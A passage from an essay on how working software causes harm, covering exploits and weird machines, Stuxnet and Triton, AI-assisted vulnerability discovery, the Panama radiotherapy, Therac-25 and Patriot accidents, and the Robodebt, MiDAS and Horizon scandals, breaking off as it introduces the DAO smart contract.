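An input that carries out such an attack is called an *exploit*. Bratus and his co-authors argue that an exploit is a program whose instructions are the borrowed pieces of code. Inside the target, these pieces together form a *weird machine* that nobody designed. A working exploit proves that this machine exists, because it makes the target do something its owners thought impossible.

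The security researcher Thomas Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), made the idea precise. A designer wants one small machine but has only a general-purpose computer, so a programmer writes software that makes the computer imitate the small machine. The computer has far more states. The thermostat should only ever be on or off, with a switch-off temperature of 21 and a name of up to eight letters. Yet a chip with one kilobyte of memory can hold 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, different patterns. Dullien divides the computer's states into three groups:

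- **Intended states** represent a state of the designer's machine.
- **Transitory states** occur on the way from one intended state to another, for example when the program has stored half of a room's name.
- **Weird states** are all the others, such as one with a switch-off temperature of 83.

The programmer thought about the intended states, but the program's function f gives a next state for every pattern the memory can hold. If an attacker gets the memory into a weird state h\*, the program goes on applying f:

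h₁ = f(h\*, x₁), h₂ = f(h₁, x₂), h₃ = f(h₂, x₃), …

The attacker supplies the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. By choosing the right sequence, she can steer the computer from one weird state to another, so her inputs work as a program and f defines what each instruction does. Dullien points out that the owner sees the code as the program and the inputs as data, while the attacker sees the inputs as the program and the contents of memory as the data.

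Dullien tested this on a program small enough to analyse fully. It stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret. When somebody sends a password, the program reveals the matching secret and deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who sends n guesses should have no more than an n in 2³² chance of getting somebody else's secret. He wrote the program in two ways and imagined an attacker who could pause it once and flip one bit of memory from 0 to 1 or back.

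The more efficient version keeps its pairs in a linked list, where each entry also holds the address of the next one. The attacker flips one bit to move one of these addresses forward by one place, so the program starts reading the next entry one place too late. It then treats a secret she stored earlier as a password, and the victim's password as an address. When she sends her old secret, the program finds a match and deletes the entry as usual, which overwrites the victim's password with a number she can predict. She sends that number and receives the victim's secret. The programmer wrote every one of these steps, and they ran in a permitted order.

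The slower version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning each time. It stores no addresses, so a flipped bit can only alter a password or a secret. Dullien proved that flipping a bit gains the attacker nothing she couldn't get by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. That many guesses would have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of success. The two versions are meant to behave identically, so a reader could not tell from a specification of inputs and outputs which one was weak.

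The proof covers one flipped bit in a 45-line program. Dullien thinks larger programs are usually exploitable if the attacker has enough time to prepare, and notes that even experts often misjudge which flaws are harmless. In 2015 he and a colleague showed that attackers can flip bits in practice, using a weakness in memory chips to gain control of an operating system's kernel. A program with no coding mistakes can therefore still enter a weird state.

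These attacks undermine premise 1 of the safety argument, that a program does only what its programmers coded. When an attacker reuses existing code, the premise is true of the instructions, which programmers wrote, but false of the behaviour, which none of them intended. When the attacker's input contains its own instructions, the premise is false of both. A program's fixed rules also help attackers, who can test an attack on their own copy and expect the same result on the target. Many systems now put code and data at random addresses to prevent this, but Dullien doubts that it will stop someone who attacks the same program repeatedly.

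An attacker still can't add outputs the equipment lacks, so the thermostat can overheat both bathrooms but do nothing else. Proofs that a program never writes past the end of a buffer rule out one common way of reaching weird states, as long as their assumptions hold.

### Stuxnet

Controllers in a factory or power station can do much more damage than a thermostat. Stuxnet was *malware*, or hostile software, that attacked industrial controllers made by Siemens. Its likely target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which used thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the malware probably arrived on a removable drive.

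Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes two separate Stuxnet attacks. The first used the system meant to protect the centrifuges. They broke often, and when one began to vibrate, the protection system closed valves to isolate it so that the rest could keep running. Stuxnet cut off the sensors and valves from the plant's control program, which then ran only when the malware allowed it to. The malware could then close valves to raise the gas pressure and damage the rotors. It also took over the monitoring system so that operators would not notice, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

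The second attack changed the centrifuges' speed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that they normally spun at up to 1,064 revolutions a second. Stuxnet sent commands to raise the speed to 1,410, roughly the point at which the aluminium rotors would fly apart, but returned it to normal after 15 minutes, possibly before the rotors reached that speed. About 27 days later it sent commands to slow them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. It also turned off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

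How much damage Stuxnet did is much less certain than how it worked. Inspectors' reports imply that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could explain this because the timing fitted and the speeds in its code matched the Iranian machines. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor drives Stuxnet looked for, and up to 10% of the centrifuges broke every year anyway. Iran's president admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic energy organisation denied any harm. Langner considers the outcome unclear. A later analysis by Albright's institute, quoted in Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed its accumulation of low-enriched uranium.

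People near a machine need it to be safe whichever program controls it, so the attack counts against fixed software even if the plant's own program never misbehaved and was only overridden by other software. Stuxnet was also narrow, pre-specified software, and somebody did code its harmful behaviour, so Premise 2 can only be true of the programmers the owner knows about.

### Triton

Refineries and chemical plants often have a separate safety system that does nothing in normal conditions and shuts the plant down in an emergency. In 2017 attackers broke into one of these systems, made by Schneider Electric, at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that their malware, Triton, added its own instructions to the safety controllers' memory and gave the attackers complete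 remote control of them. The attackers designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*.

Disabling a safety system removes the protection against the next emergency, whether an accident or a second attack, but causes no damage by itself. In this case, bugs in Triton caused a fault, several controllers detected it, and the safety system shut the plant down. According to the indictment, there were two such shutdowns. Investigators then found the malware. The attack interrupted production and put equipment and lives at risk, but the security company Nozomi Networks reports that there was no physical damage or safety incident.

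The safe state worked, with some luck. Triton was also fixed software, and it failed in a situation its developers had not foreseen. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute and has indicted one of its employees, though the indictment is only an allegation.

### When attackers improve

The risk of using a program can rise while its code stays the same. Suppose finding a particular flaw takes 1,000 hours of searching on average. If attackers spend 100 hours a year on it, the probability that they find it within a year is

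1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 10%.

If AI tools let them do the equivalent of 2,000 hours a year, it becomes

1 − e<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 86%.

For ordinary users, the program is exactly as reliable as before.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from the *patch* that repairs it. Releasing a patch makes old copies of a program more dangerous, because attackers can compare the program before and after the patch, see what was wrong, and attack anybody who has not installed it. They now use AI to do this in record time, according to an interview in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026).

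Attackers can exploit flaws soon after they are published, as an experiment by VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, showed. On 8 November 2026 it published a batch of vulnerabilities (flaws that let somebody break a program's security) in the patient record software OpenEMR. The flaws already existed, but now attackers could read about them. VulnCheck also set up vulnerable decoy servers in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 in 23 days.

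People are also finding far more flaws. The CVE list, a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, gained 49,972 entries in 2025. In February 2026 an association of security teams forecast about 59,000 for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). By November the total had reached 100,000, a VulnCheck researcher said in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Microsoft fixed 5,155 vulnerabilities from January to November, up from 1,111 in the same months of 2025, according to IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. Some of the growth in the CVE list is administrative, because more organisations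 can now add entries, according to the public tracker Zero Day Clock.

Attackers use a small fraction of these flaws, though nobody knows exactly how many. VulnCheck knew of 1,363 exploited flaws among the year's 100,000. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had added only 217 to its own list of exploited flaws by early November, and that list still includes none of the OpenEMR flaws.

Google's researchers saw attackers use 141 vulnerabilities from January to August, more than the 127 they saw in all of 2025. They suggest that most of the increase came from flaws that were already public, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw, and attackers were using it within four days of its publication. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days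 in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same tools. If attackers find a flaw at an average rate a and defenders at a rate d, the probability that attackers find it first is

a / (a + d).

If AI makes attackers and software makers both 20 times faster, the 20s cancel out and the probability stays the same. Software makers may gain more, since they have the source code and can search it before they release a program.

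Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 published vulnerabilities that people had found with AI. That is 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 of them had become CVE entries, and attackers had used one. Garrity concludes that, for now, the most advanced models are more likely to help defenders than attackers.

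His figures support this only in part. They cover flaws that researchers chose to report, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. A low percentage can also hide a rise in the number of flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the overall share of vulnerabilities that attackers use at 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier, but that share can fall just because the number of published flaws is rising so fast. By Google's count, the number that attackers use each month rose from 10.5 to 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

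Finding a flaw also protects nobody until users install the patch, and AI has done less to speed up installation. Since June 2026, US federal agencies have had three days to deal with some of the most dangerous flaws. Most organisations take far longer. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, a summary of an annual Verizon report, reports that organisations took a median of 43 days and fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before. Security teams have good reason to test patches first, because a bad one can stop a working system. US officials suspect that hurried patching contributed to some of the outages of November 2026.

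The evidence so far suggests that defenders are ahead in finding flaws, while attackers benefit from the weeks between a flaw's publication and its repair. The defenders' progress doesn't protect software that nobody updates. In June 2018, Schneider Electric corrected the weakness that Triton had used, but in March 2022 the FBI warned that some plants were still running older versions of the controller. The older code was no worse than before the attack, but by then anyone could read how Triton worked.

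## How do users and operators turn working software into a hazard?

Users sometimes enter the kind of dangerous input that attackers search for while just trying to do their jobs. They can also cause harm by trusting a program's output too much or by ignoring a warning they should have heeded. These users have good aims, unlike an institution that applies a program to a harmful policy.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

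*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) set out the terms that researchers still use for how people interact with automation. *Use* is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions, and *disuse* is relying on it too little.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automatic navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. At some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

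The fourth term, *abuse*, describes what designers and managers do when they automate a task without due regard for the people who will work with the result. The operator's job then becomes whatever the machine cannot do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may begin with a designer's or manager's decision made years earlier.

Their "misuse" is narrower than the everyday word, which also covers entering data in a way the designers never intended. Below, "over-reliance" refers to their narrower sense.

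### Panama, 2000 and 2001

Radiotherapy staff aim beams at a tumour from several directions, called fields, and place shielding blocks in each beam to protect healthy tissue. At Panama's Instituto Oncológico Nacional, physicists used a planning program to calculate how long each beam should stay on. They traced each block on an electronic tablet, and the program allowed up to four blocks per field.

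Some patients needed a fifth block, for example to protect tissue affected by earlier surgery. The program accepted more than four blocks when calculating the dose at a single point, but not when mapping the dose across the body. When an oncologist asked for maps, the physicists at first left out the smallest block, which made the dose a few per cent too low.

In August 2000 the physicists found a way to include all five blocks. They traced the blocks as if they were one, drawing one loop along the inner edges and another along the outer edges. This was also quicker, so they began to do it for patients with four blocks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later sent a team of doctors and physicists to investigate, and its *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) explains the method.

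The program accepted the shape. If the physicist traced the two loops in opposite directions, the treatment time was essentially correct. If both loops went the same way, the time was about twice as long as it should have been. The program divides the prescribed dose D by the dose rate r that it expects at the tumour:

t = D/r.

With two loops in the same direction, the software calculated a rate of about r/2, so the time became 2D/r. The real rate was still r, so the patient received r × 2D/r = 2D.

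The printout showed only faint signs of the error. Its diagram showed the blocks in the right places even when the dose calculation was wrong. The dose curves looked somewhat different for a single field, but the difference was less obvious when several fields were combined, as they always were for these patients. According to the manual, the calculation was the same whether an outline ran clockwise or anticlockwise, so a reader could easily conclude that direction never mattered. The IAEA team found that tracing even one small block in a corner with a double loop produced the error. The error therefore did not depend on the number of blocks, which had been the physicists' reason for trying the new method.

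Two physicists checked and signed each patient's chart, but they assumed the computer's figures were right and confirmed only that they had copied them correctly. The department had no written procedure for using the program, so nobody had to test the new method before treating patients with it. In February 2001, while the error was still affecting patients, outside auditors who had not been told about the new method tested the program on a field with one block and found the dose correct to within 2.1%.

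The machine's operators could have noticed that some patients' treatments lasted twice as long as those of similar patients. But they treated 70 to 80 people a day, often in the evening with no oncologist present. In November 2000 oncologists noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients and asked the physicists to review the charts. The physicists found nothing wrong, since the charts agreed with the computer. They identified the error in March 2001.

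By then it had affected 28 of the 478 patients treated for pelvic cancers in that period, according to *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*. Eight of the 28 had died by the time the IAEA team arrived in May, at least five of them probably because of the radiation. The team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

Doubling every dose more than doubles the harm, because healthy cells have less chance to repair themselves between sessions. Doctors measure absorbed radiation in grays (Gy) and usually give about 2 Gy a session. For late damage to the intestine, a total dose D given in sessions of d grays has the same effect as

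D × (d + 3)/(2 + 3)

given in ordinary sessions. A course of 25 sessions at 2 Gy comes to 50 Gy. If each session delivers 4 Gy, the total is 100 Gy, but it does as much damage as 140. At 65 Gy, between a quarter and a half of patients can expect an ulcer or perforation of the small intestine within five years.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as usual at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on with no target or filter in its path. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this, but AECL left much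 of that job to software on the Therac-25.

AECL installed 11 Therac-25 machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known overdoses. A normal session delivers about 200 rads (2 grays).

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
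| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; patient died of cancer in November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts and minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; patient died of the overdose after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Patient died of the overdose after three weeks |
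| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Patient, already terminally ill, died of complications in April |

The same operator treated both Tyler patients. Both times she typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, an easy slip because most of her patients had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to keep the other values, and started the beam. AECL had added the return-key shortcut because operators complained that entering a treatment took too long.

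She was experienced and did all this within eight seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam, and a bug made it miss any correction made after it had started. Another part of the software read the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The beam therefore came on at X-ray strength with no target or filter in the way, while the screen showed the correct prescription. This was a race condition, like the one that lost £30 from the bank account, and the operator triggered it because she was skilled enough to type quickly. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, could reproduce it at will only after practising until he typed fast enough.

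After the first beam in March, the screen showed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error, and the manual did not explain it. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, which suggested an underdose, but the reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors.

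The machine had only paused, as it did for minor problems, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P". She pressed it, as she had many times before, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, operators relied too much on the dose display and too little on the warnings, but the operators had never known a warning to mean that a patient was in danger.

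Fast editing explains only the two Tyler accidents. In the second Yakima accident, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a piece of code, which made the software skip its check on the turntable, and the operator happened to press "set" at that moment. Nobody can determine which errors caused the first three overdoses. The Therac-25 is an awkward example of working software because it had bugs that an ideal programmer would have avoided. Leveson and Turner call it unusual in this respect, because most accidents involving computers come from faulty requirements.

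Leveson and Turner also consider the operators' screen and keyboard a side issue compared with poor software engineering and the decision to depend on software for safety. The Therac-20 supports this view, since it had the same editing bug as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class started. A physicist there traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing. The students were less careful than the Tyler operator, but they hurt nobody. Leveson and Turner report that the bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

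### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot is an American system that uses radar to track and shoot down missiles and aircraft. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

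The computer classified objects by fixed rules. It compared an object's flight with stored criteria and checked whether the object answered a coded signal that friendly aircraft recognise. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. It did not answer the signal, probably because the equipment for doing so had lost power. That fault might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit.

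The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they followed their rules of engagement. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little other information about what was in the sky. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.

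A Patriot unit also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the same campaign, killing its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory.

By one measure, the system was very accurate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two, or one in 20,500. But American Patriot units fired at only 11 targets, of which nine were enemy missiles, so

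2/11 ≈ 18%

of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles instead, and the Patriots had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the figure would have been about 0.2%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. But it found that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

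Over-reliance fairly describes what happened, but it began well above the crew. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown the Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. The developers did not fully correct this problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. Hawley blames "undisciplined automation", which he defines much as Parasuraman and Riley define "abuse", and warns against putting too much blame on operators who did as they had been taught.

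### Whether these were user errors

The argument that these programs were safe until people used them badly depends on whether the designers could have foreseen the use, whether the program could have rejected it, and whether the users had any way to notice the problem.

The reply is strongest for Panama, where the manual told users to verify results independently and the physicists changed their method without doing so. A hand calculation or a measurement in a water tank would have revealed the doubled treatment time before the first patient was treated.

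Even there, the designers share the responsibility. They could hardly have predicted the double loop, but they could have expected busy people to look for a way around the four-block limit, especially when another part of the program did not have it. Engineers and lawyers often expect manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee.

The program could also have caught the mistake. The usual formula for the area inside a traced line counts clockwise and anticlockwise loops with opposite signs. Suppose a field measures 15 by 15 cm, or 225 cm², and the blocks leave 185 cm² open. Tracing the outlines of the field and the opening in opposite directions gives 225 − 185 = 40 cm², the true area of the blocks. Tracing them in the same direction gives 225 + 185 = 410 cm², which is impossible because the blocks can't be larger than the field that contains them. The program could have checked for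 this and refused the entry, but the IAEA team found that it gave no warning.

On the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, an operator could trigger an overdose by quickly correcting a typing mistake. This was ordinary use, and the manufacturer, AECL, had designed the screen to make such corrections quick. The software could have checked that the turntable's position matched the beam's strength, but apparently it did not. The operator could not have discovered the overdose from the display, which showed that the patient had received too little radiation.

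Her hospital could not easily have discovered it either. After the first Yakima accident, AECL wrote to the clinic that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL already knew of the one in Hamilton. Hager said AECL staff told him much the same after the first Tyler accident.

The mistake would have been harder to reject in the Patriot's case. Narrower criteria would have spared the Tornado but might have let a real missile through. The trade-off at Warsaw between braking too early and too late was similar. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and almost nothing to check the computer against, but their commanders had more time and knew how many friendly aircraft were flying.

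Leveson and Turner object to the label "human error" because it fits almost every cause of an accident, including a designer's failure to include a safeguard. The label also hides how often users find the fault. Hager worked out the editing problem with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them to type faster.

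AECL first wrote to every clinic with instructions to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The company did not mention the defect or warn operators that using the key could kill a patient, and the US Food and Drug Administration ordered it to write again.

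## Can harm be done entirely within the program's rules?

Software can hurt people even when it gives its users exactly what they asked for. An official may use a simple program to carry out a bad policy, or a customer may notice that a program's rules allow something their authors would never have agreed to. Such harm doesn't require a break-in, as in the Stuxnet and Triton attacks, or a wrong answer from the computer, as happened with the radiotherapy staff in Panama and the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

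### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records mostly show earnings for a whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, that compared the two sets of figures to find people it had overpaid. When the department had no fortnightly earnings for someone, it spread the yearly figure evenly across fortnights.

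Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefits only in the other half. While claiming, she truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her earnings for the year are 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, and averaging gives

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

The department's figures now show an income of A$1,000 for each fortnight she was out of work. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. At that income she would have been entitled to only A$50, so she seems to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. She is billed A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

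The division is correct, but the yearly total isn't enough to work out what she owes. The overpayment could have been anywhere from zero, if she had earned all the money before claiming, to A$6,500, if she had earned it all while claiming. Averaging gave a figure near the top of that range. It can also err in a claimant's favour. Somebody who earns nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next should lose A$50 of benefit, but on an average of A$100 she loses none.

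Income averaging works only for people with steady incomes. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person might need payslips more than five years old to disprove a debt.

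The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. A court ruled the scheme unlawful that month.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the method "patently unreliable" and described many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored advice about its legality, so the misuse was careless at best.

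The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and settled with them for A$1.2 billion in 2020 (The New Daily, 2023). In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which checked benefit claims for fraud and calculated penalties. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases from October 2013 to August 2015. A state review of some of these cases found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

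The computer had decided those cases by itself. Staff had played some part in about 28,000 others, where the results were better but still poor. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much the staff helped.

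In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a three-month quarter. A man who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would seem to have worked in March too. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

The agency reversed these cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't cooperate. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have claimed too much, but the agency had accused all of them of fraud on evidence that could not prove it.

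MiDAS also had a technical fault. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a problem with importing data meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed. A better program with complete data would still have averaged the wages, because the agency wanted it to. The agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015. Its director, Dale (2023), acknowledged the 93% error rate in a letter about the system's $78 million replacement.

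### Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon system is a different kind of case, because the program itself was wrong. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, kept the accounts of local branches from 1999, and some of its bugs made money seem to be missing. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, for example, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. She pressed Enter several times, Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

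The Post Office could have corrected such errors if it had doubted its computer. Instead, it demanded the money from the people who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft and false accounting. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covers compensation and the human impact (*Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them, and that at least 59 had contemplated suicide. He also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, though they continued to say it was accurate.

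The rest of the report is late. Williams said in July 2026 that it was still some months away, and UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which summarises a BBC story, gives early 2027 as the expected date. According to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, the police are concentrating on 15 suspects and hope to have their files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028. The government's compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

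### The presumption that computers are reliable

Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that this presumption has always been questionable because the Law Commission's conclusions were incorrect. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was sound.

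That may look like a fair compromise, since most computers work correctly most of the time. But prosecutors don't pick accounts at random. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and bugs create a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The computer is right 99.99% of the time, and it still produces

10,000 × 12 × 1/10,000 = 12 false shortfalls a year.

If 12 shortfalls are false and dishonest staff cause another 12, half of the shortfalls that reach the Post Office's investigators are false. Under the presumption, the evidence in each case counts as reliable because nothing went wrong in thousands of other accounts.

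A subpostmaster also had little chance of finding evidence of a bug, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. Experts disagree about how much the presumption contributed. In the Bentham's Gaze briefing *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, specialists in computer evidence state that the Post Office relied on it in its prosecutions. In Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist who has followed the affair for years knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anybody quoted it. Both could be right, since a court can apply the presumption without anybody mentioning it. But a court that has never heard of a bug would probably accept the computer's evidence with or without the presumption, so changing the law would do little for defendants unless they could also see the system's records.

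The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed that any reform cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leave out material that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed leaving out breathalyser readings, which is harder to justify because a breathalyser calculates its result.

In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption and let defendants challenge and test computer evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression from a meeting that the minister would rather change the rules of court than pass a new law, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026). He added that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their criminal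 courts still function. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister hinted that spring that the presumption might change, but no reform appears to have followed by December 2026.

Horizon may not have been the first such case. In the same debate, Lord Beamish described Capture, an earlier accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks and that also contained errors. He complained that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although the government had agreed to pay compensation (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into software that branches had used before Horizon.

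### The DAO

In the second kind of case, customers exploit the rules. The clearest examples involve *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain. A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers, which add new entries only when they agree that the entries follow the rules. A smart contract holds money and pays it out, without human review, when somebody sends it the right message. Often nobody can change the code after its release, so smart contracts are about as close to pure pre-specified software as anything people use.

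The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016 it raised ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million. Investors would vote on what to fund, and anyone who disagreed could withdraw their share. In simplified form, a withdrawal had three steps:

1. Look up the investor's balance.
2. Send the investor that amount.
3. Set the balance to zero.

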